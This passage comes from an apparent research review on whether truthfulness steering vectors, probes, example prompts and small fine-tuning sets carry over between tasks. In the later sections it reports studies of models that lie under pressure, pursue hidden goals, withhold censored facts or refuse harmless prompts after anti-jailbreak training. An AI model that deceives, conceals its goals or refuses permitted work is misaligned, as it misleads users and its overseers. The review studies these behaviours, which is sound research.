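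The result also calls for caution because the experiment used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and the effects were small. Several of the specific directions came from datasets of simple facts, which are much closer to SimpleQA than flattery is, so the test partly compared a close source with a distant one. The wrong answers were taken from other questions and were often ones the model would have been unlikely to give. The experiment had no random direction for comparison, and the model didn't write its own answers. All the directions came from classifiers, which tend to steer worse than the difference of averages. Repeating the comparison with differences of averages and with answers the model writes would be much more informative.

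### More evidence that detecting and steering differ

Other studies found similar gaps. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tested whether models would make up facts about invented people or things. From layer 5 onward, a probe perfectly separated questions about these from questions about real ones, but steering along the probe's direction made the fabrication worse. Another direction made the models refuse but was only a weak detector. The angle between the two directions was roughly 80 degrees (cosine 0.12–0.20 across four models). Turning the detecting direction 15 degrees toward the other one raised one type of refusal from 13% to 60% on a held-out test. A direction that detects perfectly can therefore be nearly useless for steering even when a direction close to it works fairly well.

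Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether directions transfer between models. They used neutral text to fit a linear map between the activations of each pair of models, then used the map to move probes and steering vectors from one model to the other. The probes kept 81–91% of their advantage over guessing. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria they had set in advance. This test covered transfer between models, not tasks, but the result fits the same pattern of detection transferring better than control.

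The pattern has exceptions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared a trained classifier with the difference of averages in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, the classifier detected better and the difference of averages steered better, as expected. For flattery, the reverse was true. They attribute the reversal partly to the data rather than the methods themselves. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection, so the layer where a probe works best may be a poor choice for steering.

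### Negated statements and the choice of layer

Even within a single subject, a probe can learn something that tracks truth only for some kinds of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of this form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the same probes had an AUROC close to zero between layers 4 and 10, so they labeled nearly every true statement false and nearly every false one true.

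This is probably because the probes detected whether the city and the country belonged together, and a match makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. The researchers measured how much of the variation related to truth followed each of two directions, one that reverses under negation and one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12 they were equal at about 33%, and in later layers the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for the larger share.

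More examples of the same kind would not have helped, since each probe already had 1,116 training statements. Testing on new statements from the same dataset would not have revealed the problem either. This matters for methods such as Inference-Time Intervention, which choose where to steer by how well probes do on the source task. TruthfulQA may have a similar problem in reverse. Many of its true answers deny a myth, so a probe could score well by recognising denials, which would help little on ordinary trivia. Nobody has shown that this is why the TruthfulQA probe transferred badly, but balancing the true and false answers for negation would be an easy test.

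The right layer also depends on the task. Probes could detect truth in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only much later for arithmetic and for statements that required counting. Probes trained on single facts still failed on counting at layer 25. Poulis and colleagues also trained a probe on a task closer to counting, with statements about whether exactly two of two listed cities were in a country. It scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, against 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. Scores began to drop at three cities, probably because with only two the model can check each one separately without counting. Similarly, probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step sums, and those trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

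The wording of the prompt also changed the directions. In one version, the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones, as measured by ordinary cosine. That measure can mislead, as the two-number example showed, but the old probes also did much worse on the new prompts at some layers. The question also made some tasks more alike. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts with no instruction, but its AUROC on them averaged 0.96 when the question was added. Replacing the question with random words of the same length had no such effect.

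The improvement varied by model family. In the two Gemma models, the question mainly improved how well probes trained on counting worked on simple facts. The study covered only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and didn't test steering. But anyone building a steering vector from a few examples could easily try asking the model to judge each example before recording its activations, then check whether the resulting vector works on more tasks.

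## Do examples in the prompt or a short fine-tuning run carry over?

Examples in the prompt mostly lowered scores in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with RAD, but they worked well on a very different task where the model was withholding facts it had learned. Fine-tuning on honesty data has also carried over to quite different tasks, though it took far more than ten examples. In both cases, it is often unclear whether the examples helped because they were true. A model may pick up their length or layout as easily as their accuracy, or behave differently because the prompt is longer.

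### The ten most similar questions

Prompting with examples became popular with GPT-3 in 2020. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so a few questions with good answers show it what should come next. Lin and colleagues, for instance, put a fixed list of trivia questions and answers before every TruthfulQA question. A refinement called KATE chooses the examples most similar to each question.

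Nguyen and colleagues used KATE as a baseline. For each question, it adds the ten most similar of their 100 reference questions and answers to the prompt. The table shows how many points T*I on TruthfulQA changed compared with greedy decoding without examples.

| Model | Examples from TruthfulQA | Examples from WikiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.8 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.0 | −9.2 |
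| Gemma-2-9B | +4.1 | −8.3 |
| Average | −0.4 | −5.8 |

With WikiQA examples in the prompt, all four models did worse than with no examples, while RAD gained 1.7 points on average from the same source. Distance between the tasks doesn't seem to be the main reason the prompts failed, because when the test task was WikiQA, examples from WikiQA itself did more harm on average than examples from TruthfulQA.

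The layout of the prompt may be a bigger problem. The template printed in the first version of the paper gives ten question-answer pairs, then an instruction to answer the next question in one or two sentences. It doesn't explain what the pairs are for. A model fresh from pretraining would continue the pattern, but these models were further trained as chat assistants, and in chat prompts a block of text above an instruction usually contains material to consult. In outputs printed in the revised paper, the model refers to the examples as "provided facts". A model that treats ten answers about other things as its source may well reply that they don't cover the question.

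The first version's scores for Qwen2.5-7B are consistent with the model becoming more reluctant to go beyond the examples. With TruthfulQA examples, its truthful rate rose from 60.2% to 63.1%, but its informative rate fell from 95.7% to 84.7%. A general shift toward shorter or vaguer answers could also produce this pattern.

KATE's results also changed between the two versions. With TruthfulQA examples, Qwen2.5-3B gained 0.1 points of T*I in the first version and lost 3.8 in the second. Greedy scores also changed, from 57.6 to 52.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the evaluation must have differed. For these reasons, KATE is weak evidence about prompting in general. A fairer baseline would present the examples as earlier turns of a conversation, or at least add a sentence saying they illustrate how to answer.

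### Copying the level of detail

The first version also tested prompting on biographies of computer scientists. Nguyen and colleagues gave the models either three example biographies or answers from TruthfulQA. The table shows the change from greedy decoding, in points.

| Model | Examples | Truthful | Informative | T*I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Biographies | −12.8 | +8.2 | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biographies | −3.2 | +7.0 | +0.3 |
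| Qwen2.5-14B | Biographies | +1.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TruthfulQA | +0.4 | −10.8 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | −2.0 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | +0.2 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

The TruthfulQA examples lowered T*I for all three models but hardly affected truthfulness. Nearly all of the drop for the smallest and largest models came from less informative answers. TruthfulQA's answers are short and often deny something, so they are poor examples for a task like listing a scientist's achievements.

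The example biographies had almost the opposite effect. One of them, on the philosopher Aaron Sloman, is full of details such as universities, degrees and a named prize, and has seven points although the prompt asks for five. The smallest model seems to have copied this level of detail without enough stored facts to support it, so its claims became more informative but much less often true. The largest model, which presumably stored more facts about these people, improved slightly on both measures. The test covered 128 scientists with about five claims each, so the smallest model's 12.8-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but changes of two or three points could easily be noise.

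Even examples from the target task can make a model less truthful if they train it to be specific about facts it hasn't learned. Any reference set of well-researched answers carries this risk.

### Sixteen true answers before a censored question

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used a better prompt format and a more distant target. Open models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or answer them with falsehoods. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the facts. The researchers tested ways to extract those facts with 90 questions on 12 such topics.

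For the prompting method, each model answered TruthfulQA questions, and only the correct answers were kept. Sixteen of these, chosen at random, went into the conversation before the sensitive question. Another model graded each new answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked it against a list of facts. The examples were about popular myths and the target was state censorship, so this tests transfer to another kind of untruth, the furthest step on the ladder.

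On two Qwen3 models, using the 16 examples was one of the three most reliable methods, along with fine-tuning on honesty data and having the model continue a plain-text transcript in which an "unbiased AI" speaks. The researchers also tested activation steering, which was not among the three. They then tried the examples on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, which all scored below 30 for honesty without help. Honesty scores rose substantially, and the models made fewer false claims and refused less often, though no method eliminated false answers.

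However, honesty also rose notably when Casademunt and colleagues filled the conversation with replies to random chat requests unrelated to truthfulness. They conclude that most of the benefit probably comes from having any long conversation in the prompt. Developers may have trained the censorship mainly on single questions, in which case it would be weaker after a dozen other exchanges. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and this seemed to make the model more likely to answer the next one.

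The target was also unusually favourable, because the models had already learned the facts and later training had taught them to withhold them. A refusal scores badly on completeness, so anything that gets the model to answer will tend to raise the score. With an obscure trivia question, the model may never have learned the answer.

This prompt may have worked where KATE's didn't for several reasons. Casademunt and colleagues used the model's own correct answers, formatted them as a conversation, and tried to draw out knowledge the model was withholding, while KATE used a dataset's answers in a single block and tried to correct ordinary mistakes. The first two differences would be easy to test by prompting with the model's own correct answers, formatted as a conversation, on TruthfulQA and WikiQA. If scores still fell, the kind of error would be the likely explanation.

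Prompts have looked less effective at getting a model to admit ignorance. *Alignment for Honesty*, a 2024 paper, defines an honest model as one that answers what it knows and says "I don't know" to the rest. It found that prompts alone were not enough to make a model honest in this sense, so it used fine-tuning.

### Learning from lists of names

One of the clearest cross-task tests of fine-tuning used a training task that barely resembles the target tasks. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) wanted to reduce fabrication in summaries. Checking a summary is slow, so they trained on a task that a program can check instantly. The model gets a long list of random names and must return, for example, the first five whose first name starts with E. Any name not on the list is a fabrication. Before training, two 13-billion-parameter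 models, Orca and Vicuna, gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time, and over 83% of their answers included an invented name.

The researchers trained either the whole model or only its system message, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. In the second case, they attached a string of trainable vectors to the message and left the model's weights alone. They expected this to work like a high-level instruction, which might carry over better. To stop the model from learning quirks of the name lists, they also penalised any change in its behaviour on ordinary reading-comprehension prompts. The quantity they minimised was

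L = ½ · L(names) + ½ · L(reference)

where L(names) is low when the model gives the right names, and L(reference) is low when its predictions on the ordinary prompts stay close to the original model's.

The tests covered answering search queries from retrieved web pages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from conversations between doctors and patients. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which GPT-4 found something that the source text didn't support, so lower is better.

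| Model | What they trained | Search answers | Meetings | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Nothing | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca | System message | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Orca | Whole model | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna | Nothing | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna | System message | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna | Whole model | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

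Training the system message lowered the average for both models, but clinical reports account for over four-fifths of Orca's improvement. Orca's gains on the other two tasks are less than twice their standard error, and Vicuna's meeting summaries got slightly worse. The paper reports a reduction for every model and task, but this is true only if one picks the better of the two training methods for each model and task.

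Training the whole model produced the best results on the name lists but made Orca fabricate more on two of the three real tasks. Performance on the source task predicted transfer poorly, as it did for the steering vectors that made models mention misleading cues.

One cause that Jones and colleagues identified is that correct answers to the name task never contain a line break, so a model can learn to avoid line breaks altogether. It may then stop writing where a list should begin. The reference prompts reduced this problem. Without them, training all of Vicuna raised its average fabrication rate to 58.2% and cut the average number of details in its clinical reports that matched the conversation from 17.6 to 0.2.

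A summary can also avoid fabrication by including less. With the trained system message and reference prompts, Orca's clinical reports contained 19.2% fewer details that didn't appear in the conversation and only 1.4% fewer that did, so the improvement seems real. Vicuna's gain was smaller, with 32.3% fewer unsupported details but also 14.8% fewer supported ones.

This experiment needed no human annotation of the training answers, but it used 100,000 name-list examples and 50,000 reference prompts. The researchers first tried two other source tasks, reversing the words of a sentence and interleaving two sentences, but the models' mistakes on those tasks didn't resemble hallucination. They tuned the training settings on separate search questions, so one of the three targets wasn't entirely new. The result concerns faithfulness to a supplied text and provides little evidence about errors in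 what a model remembers.

### Training a model to admit things

More recent experiments mostly train for honesty, which differs from truthfulness because an honest model says what it believes even when that belief is wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but often lied when pressured to. Training a model not to lie may therefore not correct its misconceptions.

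In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of honesty techniques on 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of safety research, reports that the best single technique was fine-tuning the models on honest replies to prompts that encouraged deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, so the training clearly carried over, but adding certain prompts raised the rate only to 65%. Steering vectors for honesty did worse than fine-tuning or simple prompts.

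The same kind of data reduced censorship. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on honest replies to deceptive instructions and on confessions to earlier deception, none of it about censored topics. They then asked each sensitive question ten times and pooled the answers. The original model correctly revealed 26% of the listed facts, and the fine-tuned model revealed 73%. The fine-tuning data didn't contain these facts, so the model must have learned them before fine-tuning.

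A third experiment comes closest to using a small reference set. Researchers at University College London and Google DeepMind trained a model on 770 examples of admitting factual errors in simple question answering. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the training carried over to much more complex tasks in which the model pursued a hidden goal. When questioned, the trained model revealed 28–100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, while the untrained one revealed none. Questioning used to detect whether a model had such a goal reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, compared with 0 for GPT-4.1 without the training.

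The 770 simple examples generalized remarkably far. But the training changed what the model admitted afterwards and did not stop it from pursuing the hidden goal. A user who wants a correct first answer would gain little unless they also asked the model to check itself. That could still be useful where a second question adds little time or expense.

Training a model to recognise lies has carried over less well than training it to avoid them. In tests Anthropic published in August 2026, fine-tuned lie detectors had an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on, but about 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. On those other kinds, fine-tuning did little better than simply asking a model whether a statement was a lie. Casademunt and colleagues also found that asking a censored model to judge its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored one.

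### Over-refusal and other side effects

A model can also become too cautious, so *Alignment for Honesty* separately measures how well a model declines questions it can't answer and how often it declines questions it could have answered. Training mostly on abstentions could make a model better at declining questions it can't answer, but also lead it to decline more questions it could have answered.

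Fine-tuning can have side effects, as Google's consistency training shows. This method trains a model to respond to a prompt the same way with and without an irrelevant addition, such as a user's mistaken opinion. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that it raised the share of non-flattering answers on MMLU from about 73% to 90%, with no loss of accuracy. Google also used the method against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. The success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless test prompts the model answered also fell, from 95% to about 75%. This side effect came from training on refusals, so training on a truthfulness set with many "I don't know" answers might have a similar one.

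Researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Anthropic tried to cancel the unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, one toward a behaviour and one toward its opposite, and subtracted one set of weight changes from the other. This should largely cancel changes common to both runs, such as changes in answer length. On TruthfulQA and TriviaQA questions with a misleading hint, the method raised accuracy from 66% to 76%, and it left accuracy without the hint unchanged. Activation steering with a similar-sized effect lowered performance.

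### Do the training answers have to be true?

*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* compares models fine-tuned on true labels with models fine-tuned on false ones, which is close to the control that RAD lacks. In one training task, the model guessed whether a text's author was male or female. To make false examples, the researchers either overwrote the model's final answer so that it contradicted its reasoning, or kept cases where the model had reasoned to the wrong answer itself. They then tested the models on Casademunt and colleagues' censorship questions, TruthfulQA, MASK and several other benchmarks. The training changed the models' behaviour in the same way whether the labels were true or false.

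Labels may still matter despite this result. A wrong guess about an author's gender is an honest mistake if the reasoning behind it is sincere, so training on it may not teach dishonesty. That explanation fits the overwritten answers less well, because their stated conclusion contradicts the reasoning just before it. At the least, the result shows that when training on true answers changes a model's score on a distant benchmark, the change isn't evidence that the answers' truth caused it.

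Casademunt and colleagues' own controls partly support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions also made the censored models more truthful, though less so than honesty data did. Replacing Alpaca's replies with ones written by DeepSeek lowered honesty instead. The content of the replies therefore mattered, but not necessarily because of how honest they were. Any further training without censored material may weaken the censorship, while replies from another censored model may help preserve it.

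If so, ordinary chat data should do much less to correct popular myths, which models learn in pretraining. *New paper shows truthfulness and instruction following don't generalize by default* offers some support, though it tested reward models, which score answers rather than write them. After fine-tuning on everyday instructions, such as requests for a healthy grocery list, these models did poorly on TruthfulQA and tended to favour answers that resembled internet text.

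RAD lacks controls that train the model on false answers and on unrelated text. For a small truthfulness set, adding both would only require training two more copies of the model. These controls would be most informative on a target task where the model's errors come from misconceptions, since censorship seems to weaken under almost any further training.

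## How many examples are enough?

A few dozen examples often do nearly as well as several hundred on the task they come from. RAD needed about 50 references to get most of its gain on TruthfulQA, and some detectors of false answers came close to their best with about 30 labels. On a different task, a few dozen examples from that task usually help more than any number of extra examples from the original one.

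### Ten answers or a hundred?

Nguyen and colleagues built five versions of RAD's lookup table, using 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 TruthfulQA references, and tested each on the same 417 questions. The figures below are point changes in T*I from greedy decoding.

| Model | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.3 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.3 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 |
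| Mistral-7B | +0.2 | +2.3 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +2.4 | +4.2 | +5.0 | +4.9 | +5.8 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.6 | +2.9 | +2.5 | +2.7 |

Ten examples gave 44% of the gain that a hundred gave over greedy decoding with no examples, and fifty gave 89%. The average score was 51.9 with greedy decoding, 53.2 with ten examples and 54.8 with a hundred. The paper concludes that ten examples "nearly reach peak performance", which is true of the scores, but the greedy decoding score is also close to the peak. Across the four models, ten examples added about 21 truthful answers, 15 of them from Gemma, while a hundred added about 50.

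The paper also states that RAD performs best overall even with ten references, and RAD's average score is 0.8 points above that of DoLa, the next best method. But at least one other method beat RAD on three of the four models. Instructive decoding scored 54.0 on Qwen2.5-7B against RAD's 53.6, and KATE scored higher than RAD on Mistral (56.7 against 55.9) and Gemma (62.4 against 60.7). The comparison with KATE is unfair to RAD because KATE had a hundred references to choose from, but instructive decoding uses none and also beat RAD on Gemma.

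Results show no clear trend beyond 50 references. Going from 100 to 400 helped two models and hurt the other two. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mixed result to noisier or conflicting matches in a larger table, but chance could explain it just as well, since the paper reports only one table per size. Taken alone, the truthful rate was highest at 100 references for all four models, possibly because the researchers used 100 references when they compared other settings, such as α and τ, on the same test questions.

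### Why 313 windows are not 313 examples

Ten references produce 313 stored windows, and the paper argues that this gives RAD plenty to retrieve. But neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, and all the windows from one answer share its topic and style. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for samples that come in clusters like this:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (c − 1) · ρ)

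N is the number of items, c is the number per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With about 31 windows per reference, the 313 windows provide as much information as about 31 independent windows if the correlation is 0.3, and as ten if it is 1. The true correlation is unknown, but 313 is certainly too high a count of independent windows.

The count also makes it unclear what an "example" is. WikiQA's references are Wikipedia sentences and produced about 23 windows each. TruthfulQA's answers tend to be shorter, yet they produced 31 to 38 windows per reference. The researchers probably stored several of the true answers that TruthfulQA lists for each question. If so, RAD's smallest set contained perhaps thirty answers to its ten questions.

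A lookup table's usefulness probably depends mostly on whether it contains a phrase like the one the model is writing. Suppose a useful phrase occurs in 5% of reference answers. The chance that at least one of ten answers contains it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty answers the chance is 92%, and with a hundred it is over 99%, so fifty answers provide most of the benefit, as they did in RAD's results.

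Phrases useful for another task would presumably be rarer in the references. If only 1% of reference answers contain a given phrase, a set of ten answers has about a 10% chance of including it, a set of a hundred 63%, and a set of four hundred 98%. By this reasoning, transfer should need a larger reference set than the source task does. RAD's cross-task tests all used a hundred references, so they can't confirm this or rule it out.

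### Why an average can settle quickly

A steering vector made from a difference of averages uses examples in another way. It doesn't need to contain a matching phrase, and each new example only refines the average. Suppose the difference between the activations for a true answer and a false one is

d(i) = m + e(i)

for the i-th pair, where m is the average over all possible pairs and e(i) is a random deviation. If the pairs are independent, the variance of an average over n of them is 1/n of the variance of one. The typical length of the error therefore shrinks with the square root of n, and halving it takes four times as many examples.

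Let k be the average squared length of e(i) divided by the squared length of m. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to m, so the cosine similarity between the estimated vector and m is roughly

1 / √(1 + k/n)

| Number of pairs, n | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
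| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The first row shows how closely a single pair typically matches the average. Ten pairs may be enough to find the direction if the match is close, but even a hundred leave a sizeable error if single pairs barely match the average.

Research on concept activation vectors, directions that separate examples of a concept from other text, supports the 1/n rule. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) computed such vectors for positive, negative and neutral adjectives in BERT, an older Google model, and found that the variance of the difference of averages closely followed 1/n. *α-TCAV* (2026) gives the same rate for vectors from a common type of classifier, but warns that the variance of scores computed from the vectors need not fall at that rate. A steered model's truthfulness depends on much more than the vector, so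 it could also stay noisy after the vector has stabilized.

### How many pairs real steering vectors needed

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun measured how the number of training pairs affects a steering vector. He used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 behaviours, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars next week. Each pair contained a question with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. For every behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then compared it with vectors computed from smaller random subsets, 25 of each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity to the reference vector passed 0.90 by 100 pairs and 0.95 by 150.

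The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, which makes them look slightly better than they are. By the formula above, a behaviour that only just reached 0.90 with 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.87 with the true average, and only about 0.5 with ten pairs. Most of the behaviours also concerned personality, politics and ethics, so the numbers for truthfulness may differ.

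Vectors settled with fewer examples for behaviours whose pairs agreed with one another, as the formula predicts. Those behaviours also tended to respond better to steering. Someone with few examples can therefore easily check whether the differences between true and false answers point in similar directions. If they are widely scattered, the set is probably too small, or the task may have no single useful direction.

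However, a vector that converges after fewer examples doesn't necessarily steer better. Braun also tried putting an instruction before each question that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and recording the activations just before the model answered. Ten pairs were then enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most behaviours, perhaps partly because every pair for a behaviour contrasted similar instructions, so much of the difference was the same each time. These vectors steered no better than the ones that converged slowly. Across the seven kinds of training prompt, steering pushed 29–43% of test samples in the wrong direction, and the vectors for one behaviour could differ greatly from one kind of prompt to another.

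More examples reduce only the random part of the error. If averaging over a set of debunked myths gives a direction that mixes truth with denial, adding ten thousand more myths would only give a more precise estimate of that wrong direction.

### Detecting false answers with 32 labels

Studies of detectors provide better evidence about small sets of examples than studies of steering do, because several of them compared a few dozen labels with a full training set. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a "Truthfulness Separator Vector". They added it to the activations at one layer while the model reread a finished answer, so it didn't change what the model wrote. They adjusted the vector until true and false answers formed two separate clusters at the last layer, then scored each new answer by which cluster it was closer to.

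Training starts with 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA or 64 for other datasets. The detector then labels a large pool of unlabelled answers, adds the 128 with the highest confidence to the training set, and trains again. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Small labelled set only | With unlabelled answers | Whole pool labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
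| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| Natural Questions | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

On TruthfulQA, using 32 labels plus unlabelled text scored within 0.013 of labelling the whole pool of about 500 examples. The test had only about 200 questions, so chance could account for a gap that small. Park and colleagues say eight labels were too few. The method also needed more than 32 labels, because they used another 100 question–answer pairs from each dataset to choose settings. The best layer was the ninth for TruthfulQA and the fourth for TriviaQA, so anyone applying the method to a new task would have to choose the layer again.

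When Park and colleagues trained the detector on TruthfulQA and tested it on TriviaQA, it scored 0.798, compared with 0.840 when trained on TriviaQA. They call this strong transfer. But SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples ten more answers and checks whether they agree with the first, scored 0.802 on TriviaQA without any labels. The transferred detector takes less compute to run because it needs no extra samples, but training on TruthfulQA labels did not make it more accurate than SelfCheckGPT.

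### Letting parts of the model vote

Ho, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *NoVo*, use labels only to choose which of a model's attention heads to rely on. Their method, short for Norm Voting, answers multiple-choice questions using the norm (length) of each head's output vector at the end of each option. Some heads tend to produce larger norms for correct options, and others produce smaller ones. The method runs 30 labelled questions through the model, measures how often each head identifies the correct option by its largest norm and by its smallest, and keeps the heads at or above the 85th percentile for accuracy. On a new question, each of these heads votes for an option and the majority wins.

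Thirty questions give only a rough estimate of a single head's accuracy. If a head is right half the time, the standard error is about nine percentage points. The method can tolerate this because it keeps many heads (251 in one test), and their different mistakes partly cancel in the vote. It also has no weights to fit. Both are good reasons to expect it to need fewer labels than a probe with thousands of weights.

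The method also produced one of the best cross-task results from a small set of labeled examples. Mistral-7B scored 53.9% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA when its most probable option was taken as its answer. The method raised this to 78.1%, with 30 school science questions as its only labeled data. Ho and colleagues repeated the draw of 30 questions 200 times, and accuracy ranged only from 77.2% to 80.8%. Across ten datasets and four models, the standard deviation between draws was nearly always below 1.5 points.

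This is strong evidence that 30 labels from one task can help a model pick true answers on another. Like other ranking tests, this one doesn't show that the model would write truer answers. The method also depends heavily on the form of the text. Removing the full stop at the end of each option cut accuracy on TruthfulQA by 25 points. The researchers also used 200 labelled questions from each of several datasets to choose the method's settings, and the figure of 30 doesn't include those labels.

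In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to smaller parts of the model. Each layer has a feed-forward block that adds together thousands of stored vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the text. Their method, TruthV, uses each number as a vote on which answer is correct and keeps the 0.1% that best identify the correct answers in 30 labelled questions.

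Using each dataset's full training set instead of 30 questions improved average accuracy on nine datasets by 2.0 points for Gemma-2-2B and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average gain was 10.4 points, and the gain on one set of science questions was 21.5. Whether 30 examples are enough therefore depends on the model as well as the method, and the only way to find out is to test with more labels.

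### More source examples or a few target ones?

For both voting methods, the researchers chose voters using the full training set of one dataset and tested them on the others. They also reported results with just 30 labelled questions from the target dataset. The counts below directly compare results using many examples from the wrong task with results using a few from the right one.

| | NoVo, Mistral-7B | TruthV, Gemma-2-2B |
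|---|---|---|
| Source–target pairs | 81 | 72 |
| 30 target questions did better | 77 | 48 |
| Full source training set did better | 4 | 23 |
| Average lead of the 30 target questions | 6.3 points | 4.2 points |

The full training sets contain thousands of questions, so a few dozen labels from the target task usually worked better than a hundred times as many from another task. Two of the four exceptions for NoVo were between SWAG and HellaSwag, which both ask how a scene would most plausibly continue. A large source set may be better when the tasks are that similar. For TruthV, one pair was a tie, and many of the exceptions came from datasets where all the sources did about equally well. Most of these datasets test common sense or reasoning, so the result is about finding correct answers in general.

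The formula for steering vectors suggests why so few target examples can win. Let r be the cosine similarity between the ideal directions for the source and target tasks. Even with unlimited source examples, the estimated vector can't match the target direction better than r. A vector from n target examples has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + k/n), which exceeds r when

n > k · r² / (1 − r²)

| Similarity of the two directions, r | Target pairs needed, k = 10 | Target pairs needed, k = 30 |
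|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 54 |
| 0.95 | 93 | 278 |

A behaviour that only just reached 0.90 with 100 pairs in Braun's experiment has a k close to 30. With that much noise, ten target pairs would match an unlimited number of source pairs if the two directions had a cosine of 0.5. This is only a rough guide, because low cosines can be misleading and the target task may have no direction that works for steering.

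Someone who knows which task a model will perform should therefore annotate examples of that task first. If the task isn't known, the best substitute seems to be a variety of examples, such as the ten from each of 41 datasets used to train the probe. Developers of general-purpose chatbots can't know the task in advance because users may ask about anything.

Checking that steering worked takes far more labels than building the reference set. Suppose steering changes the verdict on 15% of answers and produces a net gain of three percentage points. The standard error of the gain on n questions is about √(0.15/n), so the developer would need around 670 judged answers from the target task for the gain to be twice its standard error. With 30, the standard error would be about seven points, too large to tell a useful improvement from a harmful change.

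## How much does it matter which examples are chosen, and whether they are correct?

In a large reference set, a few wrong labels probably do less harm than a flaw that all the examples share. For instance, if every true answer in the set is also a denial, the model can learn to deny things, and its score on the source task may go up. In a set of ten, one or two wrong labels could matter a lot. Few of the relevant experiments test truthfulness, and most of the evidence comes from refusals, logic problems and text classification.

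Four properties of a reference set could affect how well it transfers:

- Correct labels. A false answer marked as true pushes the model toward falsehood. If the same mistake recurs, the model can pick up a false rule and apply it elsewhere.
- Variety. When all the examples share a topic or an answer, the model may treat that topic or answer as part of the task.
- Likeness to the target task. Examples from a distant task bring its habits with them, such as TruthfulQA's short answers, which are a poor model for a biography.
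- Freedom from giveaways. If the true examples differ from the false ones in length, negation or hedging, steering changes that feature too, on every task.

### When every true answer is a denial

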